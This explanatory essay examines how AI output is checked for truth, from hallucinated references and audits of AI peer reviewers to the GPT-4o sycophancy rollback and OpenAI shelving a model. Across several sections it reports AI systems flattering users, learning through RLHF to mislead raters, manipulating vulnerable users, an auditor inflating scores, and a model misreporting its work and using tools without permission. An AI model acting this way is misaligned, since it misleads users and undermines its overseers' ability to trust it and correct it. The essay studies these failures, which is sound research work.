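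That precaution is necessary because detection tools can flag real references as false. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all legitimate citations as hallucinations, while a specialised tool called CiteAudit was 97.2% accurate. Because false references are rare, even a tool that accurate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If 14 of every 10,000 references are invented and the tool wrongly flags 2.8% of the real ones, it would raise about 280 false alarms to find at most 14 inventions.

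The figure of 14 in 10,000 comes from a correction. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew that result in November. None of the 939 citations flagged by the original program was an invented reference. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, and it had mistaken fragments of tables for references.

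İlter then read the reference lists from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked. The improved software had classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine had the real work's correct identifier. A tool that accepted any working identifier for roughly the right paper would have passed both.

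Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI had similar trouble when they used software to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65, but in 22 the suspicious references were genuine, and they couldn't settle the other 13. An editor who rejected all 100 without checking would have rejected at least 22 unfairly.

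### Medical papers

False references are becoming more common in medicine too. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *Fabricated citations*, published in The Lancet. About one in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a work that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers*, the audit found 4,046 false references in 2,810 papers, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper.

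One in 277 is about 0.4%, well below the conference rates, but the audit probably missed many false references. It excluded references without a PubMed identifier, a number assigned by the main index of medical research. Practical Neurology adds that the researchers tested how often their flags were correct but not how many false references they missed. The tenfold rise is more reliable than the 0.4% figure, provided the audit missed a similar share each year.

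A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* found more than 300 suspicious articles with a crude search of reference lists for works credited to both "Doe J" and "Smith J". One was a materials-science article that the Lancet audit didn't cover, with at least nine apparently invented references.

When Topaz and colleagues ran their audit in February, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. They may be doing better with new submissions. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Publishers may be catching most of these citations, or the papers containing them may tend to be poor and get rejected for other reasons.

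### Whether one false reference should sink a paper

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Its example was an author who gives a language model part of a citation and asks for a formatted entry. The "Mineclip" reference supports the board, and a misprinted source doesn't alter an experiment's results.

*Machine learning research is not serious research*, a blog post signed "Jessica", argues that false references deserve the same treatment as invented experimental results. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a source that doesn't exist is made-up evidence, however it got there. Jessica accepts that this can happen by accident. A friend asked a language model to fix the formatting of a list of correct citations, and it added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author beside some famous researchers.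 Jessica still thinks that submitting such a list without checking it shows that getting the facts right wasn't a priority.

A commenter called Raghu goes further, arguing that a hallucinated reference is an admission that no author even glanced at the cited work. This is plainly right if a chatbot suggested the source, since nobody can read a paper that doesn't exist. But the researchers who meant to cite "Mine your own view" may have read it carefully before the reference went wrong. A reader can't tell from a false entry which of these happened, only that nobody compared the final list with the sources.

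An invented reference is a good reason to look harder at the rest of the paper. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 invented references were in two papers, which also had many other reference problems. Chris Graf, head of research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often reflect broader problems with the content. But neither the audit nor Graf's comment shows that a particular paper's experiments are wrong, and its authors may be able to prove that they aren't.

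Researchers also disagree about the penalty for papers already in print. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz prefers a correction when a paper has one or two false references incidental to its findings, and a retraction when the false references are central to its conclusions. Research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that in a review article the references can be the data, so inventing them can amount to inventing data. In the Lancet audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two false references. But Hosseini points out that the audit didn't separate critical references from less important ones, so we can't tell from it how many of those papers would need only a correction.

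Topaz's distinction seems right for published papers, because a retraction also removes sound results that other researchers may be using. A strict rule is easier to justify before publication, because it spares editors from judging how much each reference matters, and a rejected author can usually correct the list and submit again. Some journals go too far even then. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, bars authors from resubmitting a paper if she finds a hallucinated citation in it, which is too harsh for an entry like "Mineclip".

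For 2026, NeurIPS tells authors they are responsible for avoiding hallucinated citations. NeurIPS (2026) still asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality.

### What a lookup can't confirm

Topaz and colleagues point out that a reference implies both that the source exists and that it supports what the authors say. Looking up the source tests only whether it exists, so KPMG's citation for UBS would have passed. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that nobody is close to reliably detecting inaccurate or biased citations, which are a bigger problem than invented ones.

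Checking that sources exist could even make unsupported citations more common. An author who knows that a conference will run RefChecker can ask a chatbot for a real paper with a suitable title and cite it unread. One commenter on Jessica's post, who often finds incorrect references, would rather they were hallucinations than real papers that take time to read and turn out to be irrelevant. That preference is reasonable, because anyone can discover in a minute that a paper doesn't exist.

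A lookup also can't show that the authors ran their experiments. If they invented a table of results and cited 39 real papers, RefChecker would find nothing wrong, and reviewers might not either. NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read supplementary material, and its form lets them be "fairly confident" in a score without having checked the mathematics or other details carefully. Some authors submit code, which a reviewer may run after taking security precautions. Running it can show that it produces the reported numbers, but the reviewer would also have to read it to know whether it carries out the experiment the paper describes.

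## AI reviewers, with and without access to the sources

A database can confirm that a cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Human reviewers rarely have time to do this for 39 references. A language model can read a submission and write a report in a minute or two, and AI peer review came into large-scale use during 2026. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real papers and counted how many each AI reviewer found.

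### Errors planted in thirty papers

The team took 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July. The models' training data ended before both dates, so no model could have seen the correct versions. The reviewers received each paper as a clean copy and as three copies with four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors instead of 360.

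| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A result credited to an earlier paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit |
| Number | The abstract gives a ratio as 0.35 and the body gives 0.34 | 40% of cases are impossible and "the remaining 75%" are acceptable |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A mass is added to quantities that have no units |
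| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says that costs grow steeply and the body says they grow mildly |

The citation errors left every reference intact and changed only the paper's description of the cited work. A program that looks up references would have missed all of the errors.

Twelve AI reviewers took part. Six came from giving Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the paper alone, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. Newer models have since replaced all three. Two more used the same prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers. Three were existing public tools. The twelfth was the team's own system, Skepthical, which downloads cited papers, has a model compare them with the paper's claims, and runs code to check arithmetic and equations.

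A panel of three other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then read each review alongside the list of planted errors and voted on which errors the review had caught. This is much easier than reviewing, because the panel was told what the errors were. One of the researchers did the same for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132 verdicts. In the other five, the panel had counted an error as caught and the researcher had not.

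### Reading the cited papers

The table shows the share of planted errors that the main systems caught. All of them used the long instructions except Skepthical, which used the software those instructions came from.

| System | Citations, astrophysics | Citations, machine learning | Numbers, astrophysics | Numbers, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 26.7% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
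| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 57.8% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 60.0% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |

On astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and none of the other eleven systems caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code is the most useful comparison because it could have downloaded the same papers, but the logs show that it downloaded none. Similarly, The Decoder's article on the reference checker CiteAudit reports that commercial models ran no traceable searches even when the researchers told them to look references up. An editor who wants an AI reviewer to consult the sources therefore needs software that fetches them every time.

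Even Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors, mainly because it didn't select the false claims for checking. It checks one citing claim for every 10,000 characters of the paper, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. Its reviews caught 21 citation errors, but only 11 were identified in the review section that compares claims with cited papers. The other ten, or 22% of all the planted citation errors, were identified elsewhere in the reviews, and the best of the six single models caught about the same share. Reading the sources seems to have roughly doubled the number of errors caught, although a model sorted these errors by review section in a single pass and may have misplaced a few.

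If one citing claim in ten were false and a reviewer raised no false alarms, Claude Code's detection rate would reduce the false share from 10% to about 7.5%, and Skepthical's to about 5.6%. Both would be real improvements, but even with Skepthical, a reader who took "checked against the sources" to mean that the claims were sound would be wrong about one claim in eighteen.

### When the model already knows the field

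The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical caught 53.3% of the citation errors and the best systems that didn't read the sources caught between 57.8% and 60.0%. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature. They also sorted the errors by what a reader would need in order to notice them. In machine learning, someone familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors from memory, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. In astrophysics there were only four such errors. This difference explains about a quarter of the single models' improvement. The rest came from the models catching a higher share of every kind of citation error, including those that had seemed to require the cited paper.

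A model's memory of the literature can therefore serve as a truth check, because it comes from outside the paper and its authors. The law researcher who read Deloitte's report used his own knowledge in much the same way when he recognised that a colleague could not have written the book it cited. But nobody can inspect a model's memory or know in advance what it lacks. A newer model may well do better on astrophysics, but its memory won't include a paper published after its training or an invented survey of remote workers.

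A reviewer who sees only the document, and doesn't already know what its sources say, can test whether it is internally consistent and plausible. These tests work better on larger errors. Across the ten systems that caught more than a handful of the astrophysics errors, detection of citation errors rose from 8.7% for subtle ones to 24.3% for blatant ones. A reviewer might notice a lower limit on cosmic-ray energy where an upper limit belongs, but would need to open the earlier paper to tell whether a figure should be 16.5% or 14.3%.

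### What running code can check

Running code helped the model catch numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics papers. With the long instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% of numerical errors in a single call and 91.1% inside Claude Code, where it could write and run short programs. Detection of mathematical errors rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. The tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which had less arithmetic to check.

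The instructions mattered as much as the tools. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no multi-line scripts on the astrophysics papers and caught 28.8% of all errors, fewer than the 36.7% the same model caught without tools. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61.0%.

Most of the planted numerical errors contradict something else in the paper. One paper reported a 200-fold speedup that cut a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the team changed the 4 to a 6. A program can catch this error by dividing 13 hours by 200, which gives about 4 minutes. If the researchers had invented both the speedup and the 13 hours, they could easily have calculated a matching time, and the program would have found nothing wrong. Running code on a paper's own figures is an excellent way to check their consistency, but it doesn't test them against outside evidence.

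Automated checks come closer to testing truth when they start from the raw data. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a tool for AI agents that write research papers. For each number the agent types, it must also write a few lines of code that calculate the number from the project's data files. The tool reruns the code and compares the results. In a sample of 300 numbers that agents had added, people recalculated by hand the doubtful ones and some that had passed. They found 16 errors, 14 of which the tool had caught. It missed the other two because the agent's code calculated something slightly different from what the sentence claimed. In one case, the code counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the true count was 12.

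The tool also rejects data files that the agent created or changed during the session, which blocks an obvious way to cheat. It can't check whether the original files record a real experiment, because those come from the researchers. Data that a researcher fabricated would pass, much as Stephen Glass's faked notes got past The New Republic's fact-checkers.

### Seven flags for a clean paper

With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. On machine learning the figures were 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%. Readers can therefore conclude very little from "an AI reviewer found no problems" unless they also know which model it was and what its instructions were. One of the public tools, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught less than 2% of the errors in either field, presumably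 because it had only learned how a review sounds. Attaching its report to a paper would make the paper look as if it had been checked for errors when it effectively hadn't been.

False alarms were fairly rare. On the clean astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were judged clearly false, except for two small open models. On the machine learning papers, six of nine systems stayed below 10%, while the three single models with long instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Among those from the stronger systems, the panel judged 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

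These percentages are shares of flags, whereas the false-positive rate in the earlier worked example was a share of sound items. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Only about three of the 106 were clearly false, and the rest were faults that the panel confirmed or points that it couldn't settle. But an editor who held back every flagged paper would publish hardly any.

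The benchmark has other limits, most of which Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge. Fifteen papers from one day are a small sample of a field. The panel's judges often disagreed about false alarms, and no person checked those verdicts. Skepthical combines models from three companies and costs about $2.41 per paper, against roughly 50 cents for a single model, so its higher total can't be credited to source access alone. A shorter prompt of 471 words brought GPT-5.5's total on astrophysics to 68.9%, close to Skepthical's 70.6%, though 17.1% of that model's flags on clean papers were false. It reached only 28.9% on citations, which still supports fetching the sources.

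Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In the CiteAudit tests that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of fake references made for the test and wrongly rejected none of the 3,586 genuine ones. In the test using fakes from real papers, it caught only 78% and wrongly rejected nearly half of the genuine references.

### The cost of a second floor

Tests outside science also show the benefit of giving the reviewer the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked an AI system for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three web passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A second model, acting as judge, read this answer three times without the passages and found no fault with it. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one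 gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The mistaken answer was cautious and well written, and a more capable judge would have been no better able to detect the error from the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho also tested three judges on a public collection of claims labelled for whether their sources supported them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The worst judge with sources easily beat the best without them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

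The judge doesn't need the whole source. In another of their tests, giving it only the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. An editor could cut costs this way, provided that the right passages are selected.

An AI reviewer with access to the source can still miss false claims. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested a detector on answers to questions about company filings. Some of the answers contained invented facts, and the detector missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of the false answers, depending on the type of error. It caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites. A changed figure contradicts a particular line in the filing, but a wholly invented obligation may not contradict anything in it.

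It therefore matters how a reviewer treats a claim that matches no source. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which discusses AI judges of research ideas, recommends recording such a claim as unsupported rather than accepting it because nothing refutes it. The editor who couldn't find the town of Gravemont followed the same rule. The rule will sometimes count against a true claim whose source is obscure or offline, so the author needs a chance to supply it.

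### Sources that mislead the reviewer

Sometimes extra material makes a reviewer worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. Given short descriptions of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an official-looking record that omitted the replacement and so listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught only one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine.

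The models still had the descriptions that had let them catch the errors. They seem to have behaved like the second nurse in a primed check, who confirms the dose a colleague has already worked out. Labelling the record as an unverified note led these three models to catch most of the errors they had started to miss, but it also brought back the false alarms.

Repeated claims can also mislead AI judges. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests how models judge news reports. In its tests, Gemini Pro accepted claims 76% of the time when three identical reports backed them, and every time when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording doesn't show that three reporters worked independently, since a chatbot can quickly reword one agency story.

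An AI reviewer can also have the right source but check the wrong thing. *FACTWASH* (2026) looked at AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, for example by dropping the words that showed a claim was second-hand. A model given both the original and the rewrite missed 14 of the 20 rewrites that a human labeller had flagged. Its explanations show that it checked whether the main claim survived. The rewrites did keep the claim, but they dropped the warning that it might not be true.

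### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A publisher may not be able to make up for a weak AI reviewer by adding several more. Agreement among nine reviewers would be almost conclusive if their mistakes were unrelated, but AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. All of the models can therefore learn a falsehood that is common on the web, or lack a fact that is missing from it.

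Kohli used this formula to work out how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's nine models, the measured correlation of 0.391 gives the 2.2 votes mentioned earlier, and adding more models without limit would raise that only to about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. These figures come from a task that involved comparing sentences, and the exact values may not apply to checking facts.

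Consistency checks don't expose all of these shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and an observer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent. If two models both do this, an observer who doesn't know the arithmetic can't tell their verdicts from correct ones. In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

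Voting can discard a correct answer that one of the reviewers found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%. Someone who checked the statute could often have told which model was right.

Reviewers that use different evidence seem to complement each other better. In the astrophysics test, the citation errors that Skepthical caught had almost no correlation with those caught by Claude Code with the long instructions, and the same was true of numerical errors. Combining their citation flags would have caught about 60% of the errors, compared with 46.7% for Skepthical alone. Nguyen and Bagci had a similar result. Recalculating the numbers caught 14 of the 16 errors that people had found, an AI auditor caught 12, and together they caught all 16. Both comparisons are small, but they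 suggest that a publisher would gain more from a second reviewer that uses a different kind of evidence than from one made by a different company.

### Concerns that do not change the score

Finding an error is no use if the paper goes ahead unchanged. Nguyen and Bagci also altered five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, though some may have repeated it in a summary without noticing the problem. The score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, that drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

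One could defend the reviewers here, since a wrong figure in one sentence, with the right one still in the table, calls for a correction but perhaps not a rejection. The AI auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) is harder to defend. It labelled a planted flaw critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its own marking scheme required. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded the overall mark up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper recommends that models list their findings and that a fixed rule then calculate the verdict.

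*BadScientist* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers built on now-superseded models often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it for acceptance. An average score can hide such a warning, as it did for the remote-work article, so a serious flag must be able to block the paper until someone resolves it.

Comparing scores across models makes this worse, because some models mark more leniently than others. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers of conference papers. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower than people did at two of the three conferences. A paper could therefore be accepted under one model and rejected under another, even with the same threshold.

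A check doesn't always need to block faulty edits, though. Nguyen and Bagci gave an AI writing agent 24 papers with up to six planted errors each and asked it to revise them. About 3.1 errors per paper remained with no number check, and about 3.0 remained when the agent could choose whether to run one. When the check ran automatically after every edit and reported the correct value, the agent fixed or removed all the errors. Blocking the faulty edits worked equally well but took more than twice as many steps. The agent corrected errors that made the paper's results look better even after a note from the lead author told it to protect those results.

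An agent that reads every message and accepts the recalculated value doesn't need a gate. Human authors are less dependable. The lawyers, for example, never read their opponent's list of false citations. Feedback also has to be right. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the task's requirements, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%.

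With about seven flags on a clean paper, an editor can't let every flag block publication. A sensible rule would be to block on flags backed by evidence someone else can inspect, such as a passage in the cited paper that contradicts the claim or a calculation from the data that gives a different number. The author could answer the other flags as ordinary questions, and a flag about a missing source could become blocking if the author failed to produce the source.

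## A chatbot update that passed its release review

Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off. They had no quotation or calculation for others to check, and the other results looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post relatively thin. A fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It goes through the release review stage by stage and admits that the model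 had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### Agreement without invention

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model sides with the user even when the user is wrong. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a joke plan to sell faeces on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

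GPT-4o didn't have to invent anything to give these answers. An editor could have searched for the ten nonexistent books in "Heat Index", but couldn't have checked the word "genius" that way. Truth still mattered, because someone who asks whether a business plan will work wants an answer based on customers and costs, and GPT-4o's answer depended on what the person hoped to hear.

A reviewer can test for this without knowing whether the plan is any good by asking for a verdict twice, once as the plan's proud author and once as someone who dislikes it. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran tests of this kind for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When they told chatbots that the user liked or disliked an argument, the feedback shifted to match. OpenAI could have copied a method published about 18 months before the update.

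### What each stage measured

The update went through four kinds of review. The last was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those for the old one.

| Stage | What OpenAI measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
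| Expert spot checks | How the model behaved in conversation, in the judgement of experienced model designers | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do harm with it, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and how much people used it | Users seemed to like it |

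Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they mostly covered malicious users rather than, say, someone with a bad business plan. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. An update could in principle have become less truthful and still been released.

None of the stages measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research had not become part of the release process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for flattery. The review of the remote-work article had the same gap, since nobody was assigned to check accuracy, but OpenAI had put its requirement in writing.

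### Why the testers lost

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and a week later it called that decision wrong.

People who test models for a living probably notice something odd in many updates, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about an update that turned out fine. If they said this about every update, ignoring them was reasonable. But OpenAI could have postponed the launch for a few days to find out what they meant, a much smaller step than cancelling it.

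The users' approval deserved less weight than it got. As part of the update, OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra training signal, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn more of it, whether its answers have become better or only more pleasing. The test's other measures, preferences and usage, also measured what people liked.

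A few testers' unease can be stronger evidence than a large A/B test if the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one update in ten is sycophantic. Suppose 90% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones do well in an A/B test, while testers feel uneasy about 20% of sound updates and 60% of sycophantic ones. A good A/B result then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 0.89, and the unease multiplies them by three. Together they raise the probability from 10% to about 23%.

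If anything, 80% may be too low for sycophantic updates. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people rated flattering answers about their personal conflicts as higher in quality, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair the relationship. A thumbs-up reflects the perceived quality but not this reduced willingness.

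OpenAI's explanation of the cause also changed a little between its two posts. In the first, it blamed short-term feedback. In the second, it said that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model more sycophantic. The combination weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed that, though the release review did test the combined model.

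### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about a day. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This would have reversed the April decision. But someone still has to decide whether an impression is strong enough to block a launch, and a manager with another popular update would face much the same choice. The sycophancy tests are probably the more dependable reform, because a bad score is harder to dismiss than a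 tester's impression.

### Training is also a review

The thumbs-up signal damaged the model during training, before the release review began. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives a model a prompt, rates its responses using reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. The ratings depend on whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users.

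Each rating is a small review, and a careless one has worse effects than careless editing, which lets through one false article at a time. A rater who approves a false answer makes the model more likely to write others like it, and over many rounds the model can learn what that rater fails to check.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this in 2024, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small open models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programs.

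Suppose a rater approves 80% of right answers and, before training, 40% of wrong ones. An approval then halves the odds that an answer is wrong. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers by 24 points to 64%, an approval reduces those odds by only a fifth. This can happen with a rater who is as careful as before, because the answers have become harder to judge. For example, the model may pick out supporting evidence, or write a program that passes the rater's simple tests and fails on other inputs.

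A 2025 review of the experiment's code, posted on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on these figures. It reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to game. When the reviewers fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. So the study is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also from 2024, supports the general worry about user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An A/B test would be a poor way to discover this, because 98% of users would see nothing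 wrong and the other 2% would be giving thumbs up. The users were simulated, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how many real people are at risk.

### Making a wrong answer cost something

Developers also train and choose models by their scores on standard tests, which usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for confident guessing. In September 2025, they examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

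They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or three points.

| Probability of being right | Expected score, usual scoring | Expected score, three-point penalty |
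|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under the usual scoring, the model should answer in every row. With the penalty, it should answer only in the last row, and at 75% it can either answer or not.

The choice of scoring can change which model looks better. In a blog post about the research, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two percentage points. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, o4-mini scores −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, but neither had been told about a penalty, and the purpose of stating one is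 to let a model adjust.

In January 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge, to its overall index of models. The test deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining, which matches the rule at t = 0.5. Other tests in the index, such as Humanity's Last Exam, still counted only right answers. Kalai and colleagues argued that adding a few special hallucination tests would not be enough while the main tests rewarded guessing, so adding one test that penalises wrong answers is a modest start.

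The penalty also works only when somebody knows the right answer, as with birthdays. A stranger's business plan has no answer key, so the penalty would have done little to stop GPT-4o from calling such a plan genius. A company that adopted the penalty everywhere would still need to test separately for flattery.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision about a much more capable model. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) writes that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

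The model had done badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (Beaumont, 2026). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, whereas Zeff reports that OpenAI will concentrate on making future models safer instead.

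The first of the two faults concerns truth and is easier to check than flattery. If an AI agent says it tested a program, a reviewer can look for the test in the log of commands the agent ran. The log records those commands regardless of what the agent says, so it can be an independent check.

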